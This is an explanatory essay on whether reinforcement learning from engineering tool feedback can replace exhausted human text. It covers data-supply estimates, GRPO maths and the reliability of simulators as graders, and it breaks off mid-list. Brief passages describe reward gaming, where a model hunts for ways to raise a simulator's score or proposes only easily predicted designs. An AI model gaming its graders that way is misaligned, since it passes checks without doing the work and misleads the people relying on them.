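# Can feedback from engineering problems replace exhausted text as training data for AI?

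## The argument and the shortage of text it answers

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about 0.8 of an English word on average, and developers measure amounts of text in tokens. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters so that the model better predicts each next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. This gives the model its grammar, its general knowledge and at least a rough ability at most things people write about.

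Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each a complete try that includes every program the model runs along the way. A grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training changes the parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, but it may also be a set of software tests, a simulator or a measurement on a physical object, in which case nobody has to write out a good answer for the model to copy.

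Automatic graders look more attractive as good text runs short, and one proposal is to take them from engineering. A model would design a bracket, a circuit or a program. Engineers' own tools, such as compilers, structural simulators and chip-design software, or a test on a built part, would grade the design, and the model would learn from the grade. On this view, the model would never run out of training material, because there are always more engineering problems to solve.

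### How much text is left

Developers have improved language models largely by making training bigger, and bigger models need more text. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that almost every new web page added something new in the early years, so researchers could keep the same method and add pages. A small-scale study, summarised by OODA Loop in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that data accounted for most of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025. By 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was calling scraped web text the "fossil fuel" of model training.

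The most quoted estimate of the remaining supply comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They explain the method in the full paper of the same name (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which they have since rewritten. They start from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combining these figures, with the uncertainty in each, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens in the indexed web.

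The authors correct the raw total of 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and they judge that, after removing duplicates, developers can train on only 10% to 40% of it without hurting the model. But training a model on the same text more than once helps. Experiments suggest that repetition can make a data set as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size, and the authors cap the gain at 5 times because higher figures would need wastefully many passes. The two corrections largely cancel, leaving 300 trillion usable tokens.

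The exhaustion date also depends on demand. The largest data sets with published sizes held about 10 trillion tokens at the time of the estimate (Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion), and the typical size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion becomes 300 trillion in about four years. A separate calculation from computing power gives a similar result. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the most efficient recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A run on D tokens therefore has D/20 parameters and needs C = 6 × D × D/20 operations, so D = √(20C/6). For the run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations that the paper projects for 2028, D is about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock projected for that year.

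The median estimate for when the text will run out is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The estimate moves up to 2027 if models are trained on five times the efficient number of tokens per parameter, and to 2025 at a hundred times. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version used about ten times the efficient number.

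The estimate has changed a lot before. In 2022 the same group counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do, which multiplied the estimated stock by about five, and that training on the same text more than once does little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. People still use the 2024 figures. In August 2026 The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix … is 'a big mistake'* gave the same 300 trillion tokens and the same dates.

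Because demand grows 2.4-fold a year, an error of a factor of ten in the estimated stock of text shifts the date it runs out by only about two and a half years. Even someone who seriously doubts the 300 trillion figure can therefore accept that text will run short around the end of the decade, provided demand keeps growing. The assumption of continued growth is the weaker part of the argument, since developers who find text scarce will stop scaling up their use of it and use their computing power for something else.

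The shortage of text already seems to be affecting AI development. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of quantity (more of the same), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (skills absent from the data altogether). It argues that limits on quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that a lack of good web text held progress back in 2025. On this account, the overall pace kept up because developers adopted new techniques, including RL.

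### Other ways round the shortage

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for better filtering and repeated passes, so neither should be counted again. It excludes private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), enough to raise the raw total to perhaps 3 quadrillion. That would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. The researchers also doubt that anyone could use most of this text, because doing so would violate its writers' privacy, its quality is low, and it is divided among rival companies.

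Some public text is also becoming harder to get. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, cites a study of 14,000 web domains used in AI training sets by the MIT-led Data Provenance Initiative. Site owners had begun to block the programs that collect text, and for some data sets the restrictions reached 45%.

Paying people to write more does not scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Images would add the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, which Villalobos and colleagues consider too little to prevent a shortage. Developers could also keep enlarging the model without adding text, which gives gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold more computing power before they level off. Better training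 methods cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, though nobody knows how much of that comes from learning more from each token.

Developers' most common response to the shortage is synthetic text, meaning text written by models. Models can produce enough of it. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, which over a year comes close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. It is less clear what a model can learn from this text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before, which researchers call model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied that collapse occurs when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when it is added to human text. In practice, developers have sided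 with Gerstgrasser and Schaeffer's group. Microsoft's Phi-4 trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic pretraining collection of about 10 trillion tokens.

Richard Sutton is the most prominent dissenter. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for founding RL, and in August 2026 he told a podcast of the venture firm Sequoia Capital that the turn to synthetic data is "just a big mistake". According to The Next Web, he argued that no one can synthesise data about other people's minds, that the judgement of whoever chooses which synthetic data to generate limits what the model can learn, and that the world is "infinitely complex" and any simulation of it is tiny by comparison. The last point reflects what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that, as Sequoia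 Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* puts it, approximations need continuous updating.

The Next Web adds that the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked and synthetic data has worked best. That seems right, but it separates software from engineering that relies on simulators. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while a structural simulator is a simulation of the world, which is what Sutton distrusts. His argument leaves open whether a simplified model of a bracket is accurate enough to learn bracket design from. It does show that the case for learning from reality does not by itself support a proposal built on simulators, though the two are often presented together.

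Synthetic data and graded attempts also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Hugging Face's *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how developers have a model repair a fault in a real software project, run the project's tests on the repair, and keep the work as training data only if it passes. The kept text is synthetic because a model wrote it, but the tests have also graded it. The engineering argument depends on whether something outside the model checks the output, whatever the result is called.

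### Where the argument came from

Different people contributed the parts of the engineering version of the argument over a few months of 2025. In January of that year Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, said in an interview that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened in 2024. The claim was almost certainly premature for public text. The largest data sets with published sizes held around 15 trillion tokens, while the good-quality part of the indexed web, with duplicates removed, comes to something like 50 to 200 trillion by Epoch AI's figures. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only text that would still improve a strong model. Musk's remedy at the time was synthetic data, and he did not mention engineering tests. He compared the method to a model writing an essay and then grading it, and warned that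 it could introduce errors.

In April, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge that models can extract from human data is nearing its limit. Silver had led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs that learned by reinforcement learning. He and Sutton wrote that most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model "have either already been, or soon will be consumed". They also argued that a model that only imitates human data cannot reach new theorems and technologies, because these by definition lie outside that data. They want models to learn instead from experience, meaning data that a model generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens.

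Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That thousandfold increase makes the idea appealing as an answer to the shortage of text. But a proof checker is a nearly ideal grader, which a wind tunnel or flow simulator is not.

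Silver and Sutton think the source of the reward can limit what a model learns. If an expert judges a proposed recipe just by looking at it, which they call prejudgement, the model can never learn a recipe that the expert would wrongly dismiss. A grounded reward comes from the consequences, such as somebody baking the cake and reporting whether it tasted good. In one of their examples, which is close to engineering, a model looking for a stronger material might draw its reward from a simulator's measurements of tensile strength, the pull a material withstands before it breaks.

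Silver and Sutton also offer an explanation for why RL did not take over sooner. Programs had learned by RL to beat the best humans at Go and chess, but those were closed problems with a precise definition of winning, and the method did not carry over to open-ended tasks. Models trained on human text could handle a huge variety of tasks but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton want to combine the two approaches, with a reward that adapts to what a user asks for. For example, a user might say "improve my fitness", and a trained network would turn heart rate, sleep and step counts into a score. A small amount of human feedback would correct the network when it picked the wrong signals. Engineering seems to fit this scheme unusually well, since engineers already write down what a part must do and measure whether it does.

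Musk explicitly brought engineering into the argument at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025. xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on RL as it had for Grok 3, and Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported the same figure. During the presentation, one of the company's engineers raised a new data problem. He said that RL needs sufficiently hard problems with a reliable signal of right and wrong for each, and that such problems become fewer as models improve. Musk replied that written test questions were running out and that physics would have to take over, with tests such as whether a rocket reaches orbit, a car drives or a medicine works. He said that "Reality is the ultimate judge" and described the plan as RL that closes its loop around reality.

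Those words come from an automatic transcript, Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), which garbles the model's name in half a dozen ways. The exact phrasing is therefore uncertain, but the meaning is clear because Musk made the same point several times in the talk. The professional tools he named were finite element analysis, which computes how a part bends and breaks, and computational fluid dynamics, which computes how air or liquid flows around it. He rated his own companies' simulations very highly and promised that Grok would get tools of that kind later in the year. He thought the biggest difference would come from humanoid robots that could carry out physical experiments.

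ITHome's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's engineering data, except for material covered by US arms-export rules, would be used to train a Grok model of about two trillion parameters. Fortune (2026) reported in August that employees' contributions would be used too, and quoted Elon Musk: "So in a way, it will be trained on you." In an interview with China's state broadcaster on 25 September, Musk said that no one had yet made AI excellent at real-world engineering, and that data from SpaceX, and perhaps from Tesla, offered a real chance to do it (Sina, *AI编程已经卷到头了*, 2026).

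All of these are records of engineering that people have already done. A drawing, test log or failure report from 2015 can teach a model a lot, and hardly any of this material is on the public web, but a company can use it up. Engineering feedback here means the result of testing a design the model itself has just proposed, so it doesn't exist until the model makes the proposal. Training on records first and then on these graded attempts could work well, but only graded attempts could plausibly be unlimited, and most of what Musk has announced is records.

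Musk also still talks as if data were scarce. On 10 October 2026 he said that only three companies had enough coding data to build a serious superintelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, the maker of a popular code editor. He thought Google barely counted as half. Wallstreetcn's *马斯克亲口承认：全球只有3家拥有足够数据，自己不在其中* (2026) gives this as his explanation of why SpaceX paid 60 billion dollars for Cursor. His post of 28 July, "Where we are going there is no training data", seems to suggest the opposite, but it came without context and is weak evidence for any claim. Basenor's *Elon Musk* (2026), on the blog of a seller of Tesla accessories, took it to be about synthetic data.

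Neither Musk nor Silver and Sutton say in these statements that engineering problems never run out. Silver and Sutton come closest when they write that once models can act in the world, there will be "no shortage of grounded signals" to base rewards on, such as cost, error rates, energy consumption, yields and exam results. But a signal is a measurement, and it becomes a training problem only when somebody connects it to a task that a model can attempt and get results from soon enough to learn. The claim of an endless supply is best treated as the strongest form of the argument, which people may end up making when they talk about reality as the judge, but which can't be attributed to anyone in particular.

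### The premises and what they would establish

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Text is running short. Good human writing will soon stop growing fast enough to feed larger pretraining runs.
2. Graded attempts can train a model. A model that tries problems and receives only a score can acquire abilities that it did not get from text.
3. Engineering tools grade reliably. A high score from a compiler, a simulator or a test rig means that the design is good, even after the model has spent a long time looking for ways to raise the score.
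4. The problems never run out. There will always be more engineering problems, and they will go on being hard enough to teach a stronger model something.
5. What is learned carries over. Practice at engineering improves a model at other kinds of work, or at least across engineering as a whole.

According to the argument, these premises imply that data is not the binding constraint on AI progress. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits progress now, so more of the other inputs would help little.

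The argument depends less on the shortage of text than its place at the top of this list suggests. If Epoch AI's estimate turned out to be ten times too low, training on engineering problems could still be a good idea, though a less urgent one. The argument depends more on carry-over than it seems to. Web text covers almost every subject people write about, so a model learns a little of each without anyone planning it, whereas a grader covers only what it measures. If a model gets better only at what it practised, then replacing text means building problems and graders for every skill anyone wants, and engineering supplies only some of them. In Forethought's terms, engineering problems might relieve a shortage of quantity or quality but not the shortage of coverage. Forethought also judges that generalisation from RL is still fairly limited.

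Tools tend to grade most reliably on narrow, well-specified problems, such as whether a program returns the right number. Problems that require judgement across a whole project are more likely to teach something general, but no tool scores them dependably.

People who make the argument can mean three different things by its conclusion. The weak version is that engineering feedback teaches models something. This requires only that models can learn from graded attempts and that some tools grade well enough. Such training is ordinary practice in software. Hugging Face calls checking model output against tests and similar signals a cornerstone of the later stages of training.

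The middle conclusion is that engineering feedback removes data as the limit on progress today. This requires carry-over, and also an assumption missing from the five premises, that problems, graders and attempts don't take too much money, time or computing power. The supply need not be endless, as long as it outlasts the next shortage of chips or electricity.

The strong conclusion is that the supply is endless, so data will never again limit progress. In conversation, people often cite evidence for the weak conclusion as if it supported this one. For example, spending ten times as much on RL for Grok 4 shows that its developer thinks graded attempts are worth the money, but it has no bearing on whether the problems will last. At the launch, the engineer who described the training was asking where the next hard problems would come from.

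An endless supply of training data can still be useless. A computer can generate addition problems and mark them correctly forever, but a model that can already add learns nothing from more of them. Silver and Sutton therefore require that the data keep improving as the model does. An endless supply of engineering problems has to meet the same condition.

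## How a graded attempt becomes a training signal

Premise 2 is that a model can improve at a task with only a score as feedback. Developers have shown this many times, but only under certain conditions, most of which follow from how little information a score contains.

### Records, tool messages and rewards

A company that promises to train a model on "engineering data" may mean records of past work, such as SpaceX's engineering files. The supply of these records is finite, and a model learns from them as it does from any other text.

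While it works, a model reads tool messages such as compiler errors, warnings that two surfaces intersect, and tables of stresses. It can use them to repair its design in the next step, but reading them doesn't change its parameters.

Rewards change the model's parameters. The same simulator run can produce a stress table that the model reads, a score that the grader computes from that table, and, if someone saves the whole attempt, a record of it.

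Joglekar, Regmi and Shimada (2026), in *ORTHO2CAD*, used all three on one task, turning a flat engineering drawing into code that builds the part in three dimensions. Where a data set came with the code for each part, they trained a small open model to reproduce it. Where it held only the finished shapes, they used RL, rewarding the model for how closely its solid overlapped the correct one. RL made the code run more often and improved results on data sets the model had not trained on. Finally, they used GPT-5.5, a far larger commercial model, without training it. Their program ran the code GPT-5.5 wrote, drew the resulting part, compared it with the original drawing and sent the differences back to the model for another try. This method did best on every test set, beating the next best by more than 11% on average, and all of its code ran.

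The result doesn't show whether tool messages help more than rewards, because GPT-5.5 was the much stronger model from the start. It does show that the two are easy to confuse, since a model can use a simulator to produce an impressive design without getting better at designing.

Recorded attempts also become less useful for training as the model improves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two ways of training a small model on its own correct answers. In one, all the answers came from the model as it was at the start. In the other, the improving model kept generating new ones. The two methods did about equally well early on, but later the one with fresh answers did clearly better. So a store of old attempts is a poor substitute for a tool that can grade new ones.

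### From a score to a change in the parameters

Most RL on language models uses some form of the policy gradient. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model under training.) Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic update as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

- θ stands for all the model's parameters, and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since a separate setting fixes the size of the step.
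- s is the situation, meaning everything the model has in front of it: the task, its own writing so far and any tool messages.
- a is the action, here the next token, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to that token in that situation.
- ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and it gives the direction in which to move each parameter to make the token more likely.
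- Ψ is a single number for how well things turned out. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The grader only has to supply the score, Ψ, because the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters comes from the model itself. Vedder compares the process to natural selection because both favour whatever led to good outcomes without correcting any particular step.

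The tool can also be a complete black box. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of two sorts of factor: the model's probability for each token it wrote, and the probability of each response from the tool. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the tool's terms do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient:

∇θ log p(attempt) = Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here p(attempt) is the probability of the whole attempt, and Σₜ sums over the model's own tokens, numbered by t. Training therefore does not require the simulator's equations, so the grader can be a closed commercial program or a hydraulic press that pulls a part until it breaks. This is a large part of why RL seems to suit engineering.

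Using the raw reward as Ψ works badly. With rewards of 0 and 1, a failed attempt would have no effect, and a pass would get the same push on a trivial problem as on a hard one. Subtracting an average reward leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it much less noisy. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates that average with a second model about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model try the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. For attempt i the advantage, which takes the place of Ψ, is

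Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then raises the objective

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âᵢ ) − β KL(πθ ‖ πref) } ]

- E is the average over problems and over the attempts that the model happens to make at them.
- G is the number of attempts in the group, oᵢ is attempt i, and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens.
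- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current model gives to token t of attempt i, divided by the probability it had when the model made the attempt. It starts at 1.
- clip keeps that ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Together with min, which picks the smaller of two values, it removes any gain from moving a token's probability further than that in the desired direction.
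- KL(πθ ‖ πref) measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, usually the model before RL, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at designing a wall bracket that must carry a given load, and two pass in the simulator. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Dividing each attempt's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives its advantage, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for a pass and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for a failure.

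Training now makes every token in the two passing attempts more likely, including those for a stiffening rib, a pointless detour and an arithmetic slip that didn't affect the result. It makes every token in the six failures less likely, even if one of them had an excellent rib and a badly placed bolt hole. These eight results alone don't distinguish the good decisions from the accidents. If ribs do help, they will appear more often in passing attempts across thousands of groups, and the pushes in their favour will add up while pushes on irrelevant choices mostly cancel. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts a rib and had a 10% probability gets no further push from this batch once it reaches 12%.

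This explains why developers generate so many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the usual range as a few to hundreds.

If all eight brackets had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness when tasks are too hard or too easy. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a special case in which a model has settled confidently on one wrong answer. The model always scores zero, so pass/fail training never pushes it to try anything else.

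A single pass among the eight would earn +2.65, against −0.38 for each failure. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly every attempt has the same result, and that some researchers have therefore dropped the division. Without it, less weight goes to the hard problem that one attempt finally solved, which may be the most useful example in the batch. Joglekar and his co-authors used a version without the division.

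### How little a verdict contains

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a model can learn from a pass or a fail. If a model passes a fraction p of the time, the verdict on one attempt carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, because the result is then as uncertain as a coin toss. It falls to 0.72 bits at a 20% pass rate and 0.08 bits at 1%, where the model nearly always fails and another failure adds little information. The eight brackets, with a 25% pass rate, yield at most 6.5 bits in total.

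LoRA freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. If RL delivers very little information, even a tiny add-on should have room for all of it. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tests this with RL on mathematics problems. Training an add-on of about 3 million parameters, attached to a model of 8 billion, reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model. When the researchers trained on large sets of written examples instead, the smaller add-ons ran out of capacity and learning slowed.

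One team estimates that its reinforcement learning run, with roughly 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, delivered at most 320,000 bits of feedback, or one bit per attempt. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model trained this way, made 5.3 million attempts and so received at most 5.3 million bits.

Text provides far more information by this measure. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token carries at most 16 bits for a model that knows nothing, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can already predict much of what comes next. At 3 bits a token, 1.8 million tokens of text, or around fifteen novels, would carry as much information as R1-Zero could have learned from its rewards.

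The gap widens when we measure information per unit of computation. Ord assumes that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, so RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per generated token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens. Per unit of computation, then, RL on long tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining.

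RL works much better than the number of bits it supplies would suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in hundreds or thousands of updates, with gains sometimes appearing after ten. The essay proposes that this is because RL's bits are more relevant to the task. Most of the information in a web page is about which word the writer happened to choose, and only a little of it helps with designing a bracket, while the verdict on a bracket is entirely about whether the bracket works. As evidence, the essay notes that training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts supplies far more bits than RL but gives worse results.

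I find this explanation mostly convincing, though the essay is explicitly speculative. It also assumes premise 3, that the reward measures exactly what people want, which can't be taken for granted.

Ord concedes much of the point. He writes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is worth more than a hastily typed forum comment. His remaining worry is that a narrow signal may teach only a narrow skill.

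Bits per token measures how efficiently training uses computing power, so it is also not quite the right measure of whether training data will run out. Suppose a model passes a type of problem 1% of the time. An engineer's recorded solution could give it up to log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits. Without that record, the model needs about a hundred attempts to find a solution, and the pass/fail results give it up to 8 bits in total. The model gets roughly the same information but uses a hundred times as much computing power. Low information per attempt therefore increases the computing power needed to learn from feedback, but it does not make feedback scarce.

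The 2026 essay argues that RL can move a model very precisely, but only a short way from where pretraining left it, and that it could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore train first on examples that resemble the task, until attempts succeed often enough to learn from. Some programs have learned Atari games from scratch using only the score, but they needed vast amounts of play.

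Premise 2 therefore holds for tasks that a model can already do occasionally. Training can expand this set of tasks, because a method that worked once in a hundred tries can become routine, and the model can then discover by chance other methods that build on it.

*TOOLCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model of 8 billion parameters on building parts from written instructions by operating a CAD program. With prompting alone, the model succeeded 27.9% of the time. Training on recorded successful attempts raised this to 41.2%, and the full method, which adds reinforcement learning, reached 61.8%, close to the 62.7% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. These results suggest that learning from scores improves on learning from recorded attempts alone. They are weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar parts, because the 200 test cases came from the same pool of tasks as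 the recorded attempts.

### Getting more from each attempt

A single pass/fail verdict at the end of an attempt provides at most one bit of information. Engineering tools usually produce much more, and researchers have tried three ways of using the extra information.

The simplest method is to use the measurement itself as the reward, such as the share of the required load that each of the eight brackets carried in the simulator.

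| Load carried (1 = required load) | Advantage with pass/fail | Advantage with measured load |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| 1.02 | +1.73 | +0.94 |
| 0.98 | −0.58 | +0.83 |
| 0.90 | −0.58 | +0.62 |
| 0.60 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| 0.20 | −0.58 | −1.21 |
| 0 (the design would not build) | −0.58 | −1.74 |

The near miss at 0.98 now counts as a good attempt, and the design that would not build counts as much worse than the others. The model would have learned something from the group even if all eight had fallen short. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a small model's pass/fail reward on a word-sorting task stayed at zero through 100,000 attempts, because the model almost never got an answer exactly right. A graded reward, based on similarity to a larger model's answer, climbed from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. Rising similarity is weaker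 evidence of learning than correct answers, but the model learned nothing from the pass/fail reward.

The drawback of a numerical score is that somebody has to decide what it should reward. In the table, a bracket that fails by 2% is rewarded nearly as much as one that passes, and the strongest bracket scores highest even if it is needlessly heavy. Adding a penalty for weight means choosing how much strength a gram is worth. The reward for Google's AlphaChip, which arranges components on computer chips, had only three terms (wire length, congestion and density), but according to Patel and AJ its engineers needed extensive experiments to set the terms' relative weights. A finer scale also doesn't add information indefinitely. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

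A second approach is to score the intermediate steps. If a grader passes or fails each of ten stages of a design, the maximum information from one attempt rises to ten bits, and the penalty can fall closer to the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a bad final step gets no credit for the good work before it.

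Half-finished work is hard to grade. *RAPID* (2025) leaves out step rewards, citing DeepSeek's experience that it is hard to predict whether an unfinished answer is on the right track. Gong and colleagues had an easier case, because a CAD program reports at once whether an operation worked, and they turned each report into a reward. But an operation can succeed and still put a hole in the wrong place, so they also trained a second language model to judge the finished part with a yes or no. That model learned from examples that people had checked by eye, so building the grader still took some of the human labour that automatic grading was supposed to remove.

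The third approach uses the tool messages themselves. Because the tool's terms drop out of the policy gradient, a model reads every error message and file listing during RL without any training signal to predict them. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added one. Their models worked at a computer's command line, and training combined two losses, quantities that it tries to reduce:

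L = L(GRPO) + λ · L(Env)

L(GRPO) is the usual objective with its sign reversed, L(Env) measures how badly the model predicted the computer's responses to the model's commands, and λ sets the balance between them. Adding L(Env) requires no extra attempts and almost no extra computing, since the model already calculates the probabilities involved. It also lets the model learn from failed attempts, which matters in the paper's setting, where often fewer than 15% of attempts succeed.

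On a public set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with five tries at each, an 8-billion-parameter model passed 2.70% of the time when trained with plain GRPO and 5.17% when trained with ECHO. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 5.17% to 10.79%. These relative gains are large, but the number of passes is small. Out of 445 tries, the smaller model passed 12 times with GRPO and 23 with ECHO, and the larger model passed 23 and 48 times. For a model that had already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, the difference nearly vanished (7.87% against 7.64%), which suggests that predicting the tool's output partly replaces what demonstrations would have taught. In some settings the models improved without a grader, just by acting and predicting the tool's output.

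The method is sensitive to the value of λ. It helped when λ was between 0.01 and 0.05, but at 0.1 the model's performance stalled or declined, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into attempts with predictable, useless output.

Later work is less favorable to predicting everything. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, applied the same method to answering questions with a search engine, and for some small models it did worse than GRPO alone. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on questions that need several searches fell from 18.88% with GRPO alone to 17.71%. They attribute the drop to irrelevant text in the search results, which the model must also learn to predict. Their method keeps only the sentences that make the model's next response more likely, and it reached 22.06%. It needs no human labels, but it has to score every sentence separately. *Beyond Next-Observation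 Prediction* (2026) reports gains of up to about six percentage points from choosing prediction targets according to what the model needs to know for its next decision.

The same problem would probably be worse in engineering. A structural simulation can return stresses at hundreds of thousands of points, and a model that learned to reproduce them all would spend most of its training learning to imitate the simulator. A designer mostly wants to know where the part will fail first, and at what load. *WMLLM* (2026) comes closer to that by having the model predict the consequences of its proposed solution before acting, and using the prediction error as part of the training signal. Engineers do something similar when they estimate an answer by hand before running the software. The risk, as in the ECHO runs where λ was too high, is that the model can also keep its predictions accurate by proposing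 only designs whose results are easy to predict.

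## When a tool's verdict can be trusted

Premise 3 of the argument is that engineering tools grade reliably. For training, a grader is reliable if designs with higher scores serve their purpose better, and if this stays true for every design that training leads the model to propose. The second condition is hard to meet because engineers check a simulator against designs that engineers drew, while RL moves a model towards whatever scores best, including shapes that nobody has built.

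When a simulator passes a wall bracket, people take three separate things on trust:

- **The tool ran correctly.** The software solved its equations accurately, without bugs or shortcuts that change the answer. Engineers call the check for this verification.
- **The tool matches reality.** The equations and the material data describe what a physical bracket would do. Engineers call this check validation.
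- **The requirement was the right one.** The bracket has to carry the loads that people will actually put on it.

A calculation can be done correctly but use the strength of the wrong steel, and a prediction can be accurate about something that doesn't matter to the person hanging a shelf.

### What a pass establishes

| Grader | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The program is valid code | Everything about what the program does |
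| Test suite | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Geometry and rule checks | The shape is a closed solid, parts don't overlap, and dimensions obey written rules | Whether the part is strong enough, or any use |
| Structural or flow simulation | The design meets its limits if the mesh, material data, loads and physical model are right | Any of those inputs, and the limits themselves |
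| Prototype test | One built example survived the test conditions | Other copies, other conditions, years of wear |
| Service in the field | The design worked for its users in conditions nobody chose | Rare failures that haven't happened yet |

A compiler checks something very narrow and is almost never wrong about it. Field service tests what people care about, but it takes years, and the results also depend on weather, maintenance and misuse. The case for training on engineering problems relies mostly on simulation, which covers enough to be useful and is fast enough to train on. Of the three, simulation also depends most on the choices people make when setting it up.

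Physical tests have errors too. A prototype can differ from its drawing, and a wind tunnel has walls and a model support that are absent in real flight. A disagreement between a simulation and a test therefore doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

### How a structural simulator reaches its verdict

Finite element analysis, the usual method of structural simulation, takes five steps.

1. The analyst simplifies the CAD model, removing small features that would complicate the calculation without affecting strength.
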